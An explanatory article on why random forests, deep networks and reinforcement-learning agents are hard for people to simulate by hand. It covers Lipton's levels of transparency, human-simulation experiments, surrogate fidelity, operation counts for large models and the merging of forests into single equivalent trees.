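# Why random forests, deep networks and reinforcement-learning agents are hard for people to simulate and explain

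## What it means to simulate a model, and what makes one a black box

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a patient's measurements or a photograph, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a label. A training procedure, rather than a person, finds the rule that connects the two. It adjusts numbers inside the program, called parameters, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Some trained models are small enough for a person to work through by hand. Random forests, deep neural networks and reinforcement-learning agents usually are not, and someone who has every parameter of such a model can still be unable to say how it got from a given input to its output. Researchers call these models black boxes, and the field that tries to make them understandable is called interpretability or explainable AI.

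### A tree and a network, worked by hand

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each test compares one input variable, meaning one of the quantities that the model receives, with a threshold, and the result decides which branch to follow. The end of a branch, a leaf, carries the prediction. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* works through a tree for a well-known data set of 150 irises from three species, with four measurements for each flower. It has two tests:

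- If the petal is at most 2.45 cm long, predict *Iris setosa*.
- Otherwise, if the petal is at most 1.75 cm wide, predict *Iris versicolor*. If it is wider, predict *Iris virginica*.

One flower in the data has sepals 5.6 cm long and 3.0 cm wide, and petals 4.5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide. Its petal length is more than 2.45 cm, so the second test applies. Its petal width is less than 1.75 cm, so the tree predicts *versicolor*, which is correct. The prediction took two comparisons and did not use the sepal measurements. The tree misclassifies 4% of the flowers in the whole data set.

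The thresholds are parameters, which the training procedure finds by trying every possible cut on every variable and keeping the one that leaves the purest groups. Leo Breiman and three colleagues set out this procedure in a 1984 book. A common measure of impurity is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each species. The full set, with a third of each species, has impurity 2/3. A cut at 2.45 cm splits off all the *setosa* flowers, a group with impurity 0, and leaves a hundred flowers that are half *versicolor* and half *virginica*, with impurity 1/2. The average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to 1/3. With 150 flowers and four variables, the procedure compares up to 600 cuts at the first step, but a person using the finished tree doesn't need to follow any of these calculations.

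Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, that single trees tend to do poorly on new cases. Practitioners therefore often combine trees into an ensemble, a model that joins the outputs of many smaller models by voting or adding. A random forest is an ensemble of trees, often hundreds, that learn from different samples of the data and then vote.

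A neural network computes in another way. Its basic part, a unit, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a fixed offset, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation, and the weights and offsets are the parameters. Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, show a three-unit example from the textbook *Deep Learning*. It computes "exclusive or": the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units, which sit between input and output, feed one output unit:

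h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

For the input (1, 1) the first hidden unit has the activation 2 and the second has 2 − 1 = 1, so the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, as it should be. The other inputs work out as well:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The online chapter *multilayer perceptrons* explains that the hidden layer moves the input points so that the output layer can separate the two classes with one straight line, h₁ − 2h₂ = 0.5. A person can also say what the hidden units stand for, since h₁ counts the ones and h₂ is above zero only when both inputs are 1.

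Networks in practical use have the same parts, but many more of them. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Christoph Molnar writes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* that there is "no chance that we humans can follow the exact mapping".

### Lipton's three levels of transparency

The iris tree and the exclusive-or network are both easy to follow, even though people call decision trees interpretable and neural networks opaque. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that researchers made such claims without saying what they meant. Lipton divided transparency, the understanding of how a model works, into three levels: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

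A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton noticed that this can refer to the size of the model or to the length of one computation, which can grow at very different rates. For example, a tree in which every branch runs through 20 tests has 2²⁰ leaves, a little over a million. Nobody could hold the whole tree in mind, but almost anybody could work through the 20 comparisons needed for one prediction.

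Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a similar case from lending. The model refuses a loan if the applicant meets any one of hundreds of conditions, each a short combination such as a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. One met condition is therefore enough to explain a refusal. Explaining an approval is harder because it depends on none of the hundreds of conditions being met, but Rudin's example assumes that the bank need not justify approvals.

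How long a reasonable time is remains open. Lipton called it subjective, but thought human cognition so limited that the ambiguity "might only span several orders of magnitude". Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, say it depends on the situation, since someone facing an imminent disaster has less time for an explanation than someone deciding on a loan. They also found that none of the works they reviewed had run real experiments on how long people need. Some works used the size of the model instead, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, still do this, capping the depth of their decision trees to keep them simulatable. Such a cap is a guess about what people can simulate, and people make mistakes even with small models. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability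 of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants worked out the output correctly in 717 of 930 cases for a decision tree and in 556 of 930 for a small neural network.

Lipton concluded from this that no family of models is inherently transparent, a warning that later classifications often omit. A deep enough tree, an unwieldy list of rules or a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) with a great many variables can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept this in their definitions, which count a single-unit network as simulatable but not a very long rule list. Yet their overview of model types marks multi-layer networks as failing at every level of transparency, whatever their size, which would make the three-unit network above opaque. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, call the split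 between transparent and opaque families a convention, which holds partly because current applications rarely use a single-unit network. Their view seems right, since the split is a fair rule of thumb for models in actual use but depends on the size of those models.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an explanation that makes sense to a person. One example is a decision tree that Breiman's group built from the records of 215 heart-attack patients, which uses only three of 19 variables. According to the lecture notes *Decision Trees*, it tests whether the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was above 91, whether the patient is older than 62.5, and whether the patient has sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm. A doctor can dispute each of these tests separately.

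Decomposability fails when the inputs are obscure, as when engineers feed a linear model heavily processed combinations of the raw data. Even with plain inputs, a weight can be hard to explain in isolation because its sign can depend on which other variables the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has variables for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Designers still use the criterion. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) calls for both simulatability and decomposability, so that a biologist can trace a prediction to particular sequence patterns and plan an experiment on them.

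Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution. Nobody could guarantee that training a deep network would work on a new problem. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues instead use the term for a user's ability to understand how a model gets from input to output. They also nest the levels of transparency, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's levels do not nest. A linear model with ten thousand engineered variables can have a provably unique solution without being simulatable or decomposable, and the exclusive-or network is both simulatable and decomposable even though its training has no such guarantee. Lipton's version is more useful here because a person can follow a prediction using the finished model, without knowing how its parameters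 were learned.

### Following the steps and predicting the result

People can sometimes predict a model's output without following its computation. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) gives a formal condition for successful prediction. Write f for the model, h for the person's mental model of it, and τ for the translation of inputs and outputs into terms that the person uses. The person can predict f if

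h(τ(x)) = τ(f(x))

for every input x. In words, translating the input and then reasoning about it gives the same result as running the model and then translating its output. Nothing in the equation requires h to work the way f does. Someone who has watched the iris tree for a while may settle on "tiny petals, *setosa*" and be right every time about that species without ever learning the figure 2.45.

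Researchers who evaluate explanations use "simulatability" in this looser sense. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how accurately a person or other evaluator can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. Lipton's sense is stricter because it requires the person to work out the output from the model itself. Predicting outputs well therefore doesn't show that someone has followed the calculation.

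### Too complicated, or secret

Rudin calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. COMPAS, a score for the risk that someone will be arrested again, was widely used for bail and parole decisions in the United States when Rudin wrote. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks COMPAS would be an interpretable model if the company released it. A random forest whose code and parameters are on a public website is not proprietary, but it is a black box because it is too complicated to comprehend.

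Publishing COMPAS would stop it from being a black box, but the public forest remains one even though outsiders know its variables and form and can run it on any input, because they still cannot follow it. Some models are both secret and complicated. Rudin points to an incentive for this, which is that competitors can easily reverse-engineer a very sparse formula, so a company whose business depends on keeping its formula secret has a reason to complicate it.

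### Explanations made after training

For models that are not transparent, researchers turn to post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a trained model's behaviour that need not describe how it computes. Lipton compares them to people's explanations of their own decisions, which may come from a different process than the decisions themselves. Post-hoc explanation lets researchers keep using the original model without losing accuracy, but the explanations can be plausible and wrong. In a system that Lipton describes, by Samantha Krening and colleagues, one model chooses actions and a second learns to put the strategy into words. The second model is trained to produce explanations like those human players had given, so its explanations may sound sensible but misdescribe what the first model did.

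Some post-hoc methods are meant to explain less. An attribution, for example, scores how much each input variable contributed to a prediction but leaves out the rules and steps that led to it. Molnar adds that the line between interpretable models and post-hoc methods is blurred. Even logistic regression, a standard "interpretable" model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, needs some processing after training before anyone can read its coefficients in terms of odds.

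Explanations also differ in scope. Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable if a person can understand its whole logic and follow the reasoning to every possible outcome, and locally interpretable if a person can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. For the iris tree, the two tests that classified the sample flower are a local explanation, and the complete tree is a global one. A saliency map, a common local explanation for an image network, highlights the pixels that would most affect the output if they changed. Lipton cautions that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

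A surrogate model, which is a simpler model that researchers fit to imitate the outputs of the complex one, can serve either purpose. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) defines a global surrogate as one that approximates the black box over the whole training set, and a local surrogate as one that approximates it only near one input.

Fidelity measures how closely an explanation or surrogate agrees with the model it describes. Guidotti and colleagues compute it like accuracy, but with the black box's outputs in place of the true answers. A surrogate's fidelity can differ from its accuracy. Suppose a black box is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a surrogate agrees with it on 90. The surrogate is right on all 100 if it disagrees on the 10 cases the black box gets wrong, but on only 80 if it disagrees on 10 that the black box gets right. Belle and Papantonis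 report that researchers mostly check a simplified model by comparing its accuracy with the original's. This is a weak test of fidelity, because two models that are each right on 90 of the 100 cases can disagree on as many as 20.

A surrogate with high fidelity may still compute its outputs differently from the original model. Rudin, who argues against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, imagines a surrogate that predicts re-arrest from race while the original uses age and criminal history. Their outputs could largely match because race correlates with age and criminal history.

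Fidelity also costs readability, because a closer imitation often has to be a larger one. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) treats the choice of surrogate as a minimisation of

misfit + λ × complexity,

where complexity may be the depth of a tree or the number of rules, and λ sets how much agreement the designer will give up for a shorter explanation. A global surrogate can smooth away regions in which the black box behaves differently, so the same work recommends flagging the places where it is unreliable.

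### Five sources of difficulty

Five things stand between a person and a simulation of the larger models, and many models combine several of them.

- The amount of arithmetic. Each multiplication in an image network is as easy as those in the exclusive-or example, but there may be millions for one picture.
- The merging of many models. A single tree consists of simple if-then rules, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) attributes the lost transparency of forests to the combination of a large number of trees. Every tree in the forest still has a readable path. The vote has none.
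- Internal parts with no evident meaning. Training gives a hidden unit whatever role helps to reduce error, and nobody labels the result. Most units are harder to describe than "both inputs are 1".
- Memory carried over time. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. To work out its output at the fiftieth word, a person must first compute the 49 earlier states.
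- Dependence on an environment. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Its actions change the situations it meets next, so a person who can compute any single action must also simulate the surroundings to know where the agent will end up. Lipton's analysis mainly concerns models that make predictions and leaves reinforcement learning aside.

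## How much of a model's arithmetic people can follow by hand

Designers who limit the size of a model so that people can simulate it need to know how much calculation people can manage. Dylan Slack and three colleagues tried to measure this in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They paid 1,000 people on the online platform Prolific to run three small models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network.

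### Three small models on a worksheet

The researchers invented the data so nobody could answer from general knowledge. Each case had two, three or five input variables with names like a and b, and the answer was yes or no. They had also planned a ten-variable version but dropped it after seeing how long people took in a pilot.

Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. The logistic regression came as a worksheet with blanks. Participants had to multiply each input by its weight, add up the products and an offset to get a total T, work out

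1 / (1 + 2.7^(−T)),

and answer yes if the result was at least 0.5. The network came with a similar worksheet for each unit and a page for each layer. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. For this question participants could look at their earlier working, but they had no blanks in which to redo it.

Half of the correct answers were yes, and the change reversed the answer half of the time, so someone who guessed would get about half of the questions right. The results cover the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem correctly and said they had made a full attempt.

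| Model | Correct on original input | Correct on changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Lucky guesses inflate these figures. If everyone who couldn't follow a model guessed, a score of 60% on the network would mean only about 20% of people had followed it. The same calculation gives 27% for the logistic regression and 54% for the tree. On the changed input, the network's score was statistically no different from guessing.

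One network worksheet reproduced in the paper shows what the second question involved. The inputs, a = −85 and b = −17, feed three hidden units, whose activations are 206.54, 16.42 and 0. These feed three more units, whose totals are −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06. A unit with a negative total has an activation of 0, so the output unit receives only zeros. Its total is therefore its own offset, −4.78, which makes the answer no.

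Suppose that a is −89 instead. A person could redo all 18 multiplications, but it is quicker to look at the second row of units. The total of −0.83 cannot change, because all the weights leading to it are zero. The other two totals are far below zero, and the new value of a moves them by less than 11. All three units therefore stay at 0, and the answer is still no. Someone who knows how networks work can see this in a few seconds, but the worksheet taught people only how to do the sums.

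### What an operation costs a person

To compare models of different types, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to run each model on a given input. At each branching point of a tree, their program fetches a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and compares the value with the threshold. The leaf adds two more operations. A path with d tests therefore takes 3d + 2 operations, which is 17 for five tests and 32 for ten.

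People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. Accuracy clearly fell as the number rose for trees, but not for logistic regressions or networks, possibly because their operation counts varied less. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which led the researchers to suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. However, only networks were that large, so the experiment could not separate the effect of a long calculation from that of the model type.

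The figure of 100 is best read as a rough order of magnitude. The count weights checking a number against a threshold the same as multiplying −85 by −2.42, and a person following a 32-operation path makes only ten comparisons. The tree also had the advantage of being shown as a flow chart, while the other models were shown as pages of sums, so the experiment compared presentation formats as well as models. A fault in the survey lost the data for two of the tree inputs. No direct replication appears to exist, but other experiments have looked at what makes a model slow or hard to follow.

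Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested people on rule sets, or lists of if-then rules, that described which foods or medicines suited an imaginary alien. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a changed input would change the recommendation. Each extra line added about one second to the response time, and each extra term in a rule's conclusion added about two. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that several rules share, added about six. Repeating the same condition in more rules had no significant effect.

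People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was named and defined on a separate line than when it was spelled out inside the rules. This is surprising, since programmers and mathematicians define terms to make things easier to read. The researchers suspect the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan.

None of these complications significantly reduced accuracy, which seems to conflict with Slack's result for trees. But Lage's group told participants to put accuracy before speed, and kept only the 367 of 900 recruits who did well enough on practice questions. People who can do the task can slow down to avoid mistakes when they have plenty of time, but not when they have a deadline. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), participants used a decision tree to label objects as hostile or not, in rounds of 120 seconds.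 Their results roughly matched those of a person who takes 12 seconds per object, labels ten properly and guesses the rest.

Rules can also be harder to follow when their order matters. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 students made predictions with five kinds of rule model and were least accurate with a list joined by "else-if". A rule in such a list applies only if none of the rules above it does, so the reader has to keep track of those too.

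### When people can see the calculation

Showing people a model's arithmetic can make its output harder for them to predict. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so only the presentation differed.

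In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who could see the weights of the two-input model came closest, as the researchers had expected. The worst guesses came from people who could see the weights of the eight-input model, who did worse even than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but it came out the same way in both experiments.

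They also tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The researchers attributed this to information overload, arguing that participants who were busy with the numbers overlooked the odd apartment. In a fourth experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, which supports this explanation. The difference was also absent from the third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

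Visible weights can still be useful despite these results. The researchers used them to find the flaw, since anyone who reads "$350,000 per bathroom" can think of an apartment that the model will misprice. Their participants had to price one apartment after another and had less reason to look for such cases.

### From one tree to a language model

The models in these experiments are tiny. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) allows two seconds for a mental calculation with two-digit precision. The rough estimates below of how long larger models would take apply that rate to every operation and assume a working year of 2,000 hours.

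Working through a random forest of 500 trees by hand, with ten tests on each tree's path, takes 32 operations per tree, or 16,000 in total. At about two seconds per operation, that is about nine hours. Counting the votes adds a little more.

ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, would take far longer. It needs 3.8 billion multiply-adds to classify one picture, according to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Each multiply-add is a multiplication followed by an addition, so a person would have to do 7.6 billion operations, which would take about 2,100 working years. The 18-layer version would still take 1,000.

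A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a leading model whose parameters anyone can download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The model is divided into blocks called experts and uses only 16 of the 896 for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. Each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes about 208 billion operations. This excludes comparing the token with earlier ones, which takes more work as the text gets longer.

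| Calculation | Operations | Time at 2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, path of ten tests | 32 | about 1 minute |
| Forest of 500 such trees | 16,000 | about 9 hours |
| ResNet-50, one picture | 7.6 billion | about 2,100 working years |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, one token | about 208 billion | about 58,000 working years |

Two seconds per operation is probably too short for the networks. At that rate, 100 operations would take a little over three minutes, whereas some of Slack's participants needed more than half an hour for a network of three-unit layers. Two seconds may be too long for the forest, since people do many of a tree's operations at a glance. At the 2025 experiment's 12 seconds per tree, 500 trees would take an hour and 40 minutes.

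Even with these corrections, a determined person could run the forest by hand in a day or two, but nobody could run ResNet-50 on one picture in a lifetime. A person who made one mistake in every 10,000 operations would make one or two in the forest and about 760,000 in ResNet-50.

### Predicting the output without doing the sums

Operation counts, and the times based on them, assume that a person does every step. Someone with a good abstraction of the model, like the "tiny petals" rule for *Iris setosa*, can skip most of the steps. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 does about a million additions, but a person who knows that the sum of the first n numbers is n(n + 1)/2 can get the same answer, 500,000,500,000, in three steps.

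People look for shortcuts even in small models. Slack's logistic regression worksheet ends with an awkward formula, but its value is above 0.5 exactly when T is positive, so the sign of T is enough to get the answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting a small network's output from a simplified version of it, either a linear model or a tree. Some students with the linear model multiplied and added, though they rounded the numbers and ignored small terms. Others did no arithmetic and instead looked at bars showing whether each input was high or low, remembered which way each input pushed the answer, and judged the balance by eye.

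The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 340 people and built a computer model of how the participants reasoned. In this simulation, judging by eye was right 73% of the time on wine data, compared with 48% for approximate arithmetic. Arithmetic did better on mushroom data, at 63% compared with 53%, which the researchers attribute to smaller numbers that were easier to multiply.

With the decision tree in front of them, participants predicted the network's output correctly in 79% of the mushroom cases and 75% of the wine cases. From memory, they were right in 64% of both. People who had learned from the linear model did about as well without it as with it. A few rough weights are apparently easier to remember than exact thresholds and the order in which to apply them.

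Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something similar by accident. In a pilot for their third experiment, people who had seen the two-input model estimated prices close to its predictions before seeing them, probably because they had learned the weights from earlier apartments. This spoiled the measurement, so the researchers had to redesign the experiment.

An abstraction can also work for ordinary cases and fail on unusual ones. People who could not see the apartment model's weights guessed too low when asked what it would predict for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. They seem to have assumed that the model would adjust for the unusual number of bathrooms, as a sensible buyer would, but it did not.

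## Random forests and boosted trees: a vote with no single path

Someone who spends nine hours working through a forest of 500 trees follows 500 different paths, some ending in the winning answer and some in a losing one. The path to the leaf explained the iris tree's prediction, but no single path explains a forest's prediction, because the training procedure is designed to make its trees differ.

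### Growing a random forest

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, set out the standard procedure. For every tree, a program takes three steps:

1. It draws a new training set from the original examples, at random and with replacement. Some examples turn up several times, and about a third do not turn up at all.
2. At each branching point it picks a few input variables at random, and looks for the best test among those variables only.
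3. It goes on splitting until the leaves hold very few examples, and does not prune the tree afterwards.

The finished trees vote, and the most popular class wins. If the output is a number, the forest averages the trees' predictions. Bagging is the name for this combining step together with the resampling in step 1. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, give the usual settings as 500 trees, the default in a popular software package, and, for classification, a draw of about √p of the p variables at each branching point. With the four iris measurements, that means drawing two. One draw in six contains only the two sepal measurements, so about a sixth of the trees have to start with a variable that the single iris tree never used.

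Such handicaps make each tree worse, but they also make the trees err on different cases. Suppose that three trees are each right 70% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is right 70% of the time too. If their errors are independent, it is right 78% of the time, and with a few hundred independent trees it would almost never be wrong. Real trees fall somewhere in between. Breiman proved that

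error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s²,

where s, the strength, is the average lead of the right class over its closest rival as a share of the votes, and ρ measures how far the trees tend to be right and wrong on the same cases. With a strength of 0.6, the bound is 71% if ρ is 0.4 and 18% if ρ is 0.1. Breiman thought the bound was probably loose and used it as a guide to what matters.

In Breiman's experiments, the forest made fewer errors than its average tree on all 19 data sets. The average tree misclassified 30.4% of cases in a vowel data set, and the forest misclassified 3.4%. On German credit records, the figures were 33.3% and 24.4%. These comparisons slightly overstate the forest's advantage, because a tree grown to be used alone would not have the restrictions placed on trees in a forest.

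Breiman also tried using a single randomly chosen variable at each branching point. To Breiman's surprise, this barely affected accuracy, and the error on the vowel data was 3.3%. A variable near the top of a tree in such a forest may be there by chance, so a reader learns little from finding it there.

The conditions along a tree's path form a rule. Rapp, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2019) point out in *Simplifying Random Forests* that an input meets exactly one such rule in every tree, and that the random draws make these rules a variety of alternative explanations. If ρ, the correlation between trees, were 1, all the trees would agree and a person could read any one of them, but the others would be redundant.

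### Boosting: trees that correct a running total

Boosting builds its trees one after another. AdaBoost, an early version, gives more weight to the examples that the latest tree got wrong, then grows the next tree. In gradient boosting, which is now common, each new tree is trained to predict the errors that remain, and the model's output is the sum of all the trees' predictions.

Say a household earns $90,000 and the first tree predicts $60,000. The second tree adds $18,000 for households of this kind and the third adds $7,000, for a total of $85,000. A rule in the third tree corrects the error of the first two, so it is hard to interpret without them. It might subtract $5,000 for a university degree, even though graduates earn more, because the earlier trees overestimated their income. Each tree in a random forest, by contrast, is a complete model of the problem.

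In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) fitted a boosted model of 500 trees, each with six levels of tests, to household income in the General Social Survey. A full tree of this depth has 2⁶ = 64 leaves, so writing out the model takes 500 × 64 = 32,000 rules. Only 500 of these apply to any one household, one from each tree, but they contain 3,000 conditions. The model accounted for 55% of the variation in income among new respondents, compared with 28% for a single tree with four leaves, though a larger single tree might have narrowed the gap. Liu and colleagues recall that Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

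### Three trees and three applicants

A forest small enough to follow shows what happens to the reasons for each tree's prediction when the trees vote. Suppose three trees use an applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, to predict whether the applicant will repay a loan.

- Tree A: if income is at most 30, predict default. Otherwise, predict repayment if debt is at most 20, and default if it is higher.
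- Tree B: if debt is at most 10, predict repayment. Otherwise, predict repayment if income is above 50, and default if it is not.
- Tree C: predict repayment if income is above 40, and default if it is not.

The first applicant earns 45 and owes 15. In tree A, 45 is above 30 and 15 is below 20, so the prediction is repayment. In tree B, 15 is above 10 and 45 is below 50, so it is default. In tree C, 45 is above 40, so it is repayment, which wins by two votes to one. Two more applicants get the same result:

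| Income | Debt | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | repay | default | repay | repay, 2 to 1 |
| 35 | 5 | repay | repay | default | repay, 2 to 1 |
| 60 | 25 | default | repay | repay | repay, 2 to 1 |

A different pair of trees makes up the majority each time, and the trees within a pair reach the same vote through different tests. For the first applicant, tree A's path includes a test on debt, while tree C's path tests only income.

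A person also cannot tell from one tree alone whether crossing its threshold would change the vote. If the first applicant's income fell to 38, tree C would switch to default, and so would the vote. If an applicant with a debt of 5 had the same drop in income, tree C would also switch, but trees A and B would outvote it.

### Counting the cells

The income thresholds (30, 40 and 50) create four ranges, and the debt thresholds (10 and 20) create three. Together they divide all possible applicants into 4 × 3 = 12 cells. No tree has a threshold inside a cell, so all applicants in the same cell get the same three votes.

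| | Income up to 30 | 30 to 40 | 40 to 50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt over 20 | default | default | default | repay |
| Debt 10 to 20 | default | default | repay | repay |
| Debt up to 10 | default | repay | repay | repay |

The table shows a sensible policy in which people with more debt need a higher income. None of the three trees contains this policy, and it appears only when someone works out the vote in every cell.

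That is easy for 12 cells. A variable with k thresholds has k + 1 intervals, and the number of cells is the product of these interval counts over all the input variables. Nine variables with five thresholds each give 6⁹ cells, or about ten million, from only 45 different tests. A forest of ten small trees can have more tests than that. Many neighbouring cells share an answer, so a shorter description may exist, but finding it takes further work.

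### The smallest tree with the same answers

A single tree can make the same predictions as the loan forest. If income is at most 40, it predicts repayment only when debt is at most 10 and income is above 30. If income is above 40, it predicts default only when debt is above 20 and income is at most 50. This tree has six leaves, compared with eight in the forest, and needs at most three tests. No equivalent tree has fewer leaves, because each leaf covers a rectangle of the table with a single answer, and no such rectangle can contain two of the six cells along the diagonal border between "default" and "repay".

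Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, wrote a program that, given enough time, finds the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as a forest for every possible input. It works for any forest. Earlier methods, and many since, produce a tree or a set of rules that only roughly imitates the forest.

Their program works on regions, which are rectangular blocks of cells. If all the cells in a region have the same answer, a single leaf is enough and the depth is 0. Otherwise the program tries every threshold that cuts the region in two, finds the depth of the best tree for each side by the same method, and takes the larger of the two. It keeps the cut for which this number is smallest, and adds 1 for the cut itself:

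depth(region) = 1 + min over cuts of max(depth(one side), depth(other side)).

The loan table has five possible first cuts. Cutting at an income of 40 leaves two regions that each need a depth of 2, so the whole table needs a depth of 3.

The program stores the result for each region because the same regions recur, but there can be a great many of them. The loan table has 60, and the grid with nine variables and five thresholds each has about 794 billion. When the aim is the smallest depth, the program can find the best position for a cut without trying every one. This works because, as the cut moves to the right, the region on its left grows and never needs a shallower tree, while the region on its right shrinks and never needs a deeper one. The shortcut does not apply to minimising the number of leaves, which took 23 minutes for breast-cancer data, compared with 39 seconds for minimising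 the depth.

No shortcut is likely to work for every forest, because the problem is NP-hard: a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃".

Vidal and colleagues turn any list of k clauses into a forest. Each clause becomes a tree with three tests, which votes "true" if the clause holds. They then add k − 1 trees that always vote "false". A majority of the 2k − 1 trees is k, so the forest answers "true" only when every clause holds. If no choice of values satisfies all the clauses, the forest always answers "false", and the smallest equivalent tree is a single "false" leaf. Anyone who could find the smallest tree quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT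 quickly.

Each tree in this forest is easy to read, so the difficulty comes entirely from the vote. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved a related result, that explaining ensembles remains intractable even if every member has a small fixed size.

### Where the complexity lies

Vidal and colleagues ran their program on six data sets, using forests of ten trees with at most three levels of tests. The table gives the average number of leaves over ten runs. The last column shows the trees of smallest depth after the researchers pruned every split that had no training examples on one side.

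| Data | Forest | Single tree, smallest depth | Single tree, fewest leaves | Smallest depth, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

With the fewest possible leaves, the single tree is smaller than the forest on three data sets and several times larger on the other three, a split that the averages hide. Even the large trees are quick to use. On average, the trees of smallest depth need at most about nine tests, while the forest can need 30. Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the length of one computation, and here merging the trees made the computation shorter and, in most cases, the model larger.

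Pruning removed 94% of the leaves on average, and accuracy on new cases only fell from 80.4% to 80.3%. Most of the merged tree's leaves therefore covered combinations of values that did not occur in the training data. Some of these combinations are impossible, such as a pregnant man, while others had not occurred yet. The breast-cancer data cover 683 patients, who can occupy at most 683 of what may be millions of cells. Pruning lowered accuracy on these data from 95.3% to 94.6%, or about five fewer patients classified correctly. The pruned tree is no longer equivalent to the forest, and the test cases came from the same sources as the training data, so the loss could be greater for a different group of patients.

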